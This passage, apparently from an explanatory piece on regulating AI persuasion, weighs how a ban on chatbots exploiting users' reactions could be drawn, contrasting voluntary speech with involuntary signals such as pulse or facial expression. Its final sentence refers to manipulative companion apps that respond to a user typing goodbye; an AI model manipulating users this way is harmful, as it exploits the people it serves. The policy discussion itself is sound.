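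Taken literally, though, the ban would also cover much of ordinary conversation. If a customer says that a jacket is too expensive and a chatbot suggests a cheaper one, the chatbot is using a verbal reaction to make a sale. A narrower ban could allow responses to what people choose to say and prohibit persuasion based on involuntary signals, such as brain activity, pulse and facial expression. Legislators would then have to decide whether tone of voice is voluntary, and whether to exempt helpful persuasion, such as well-timed reminders to take medicine. The narrower ban would also not cover the manipulative companion apps, because they respond to a goodbye that the user types.
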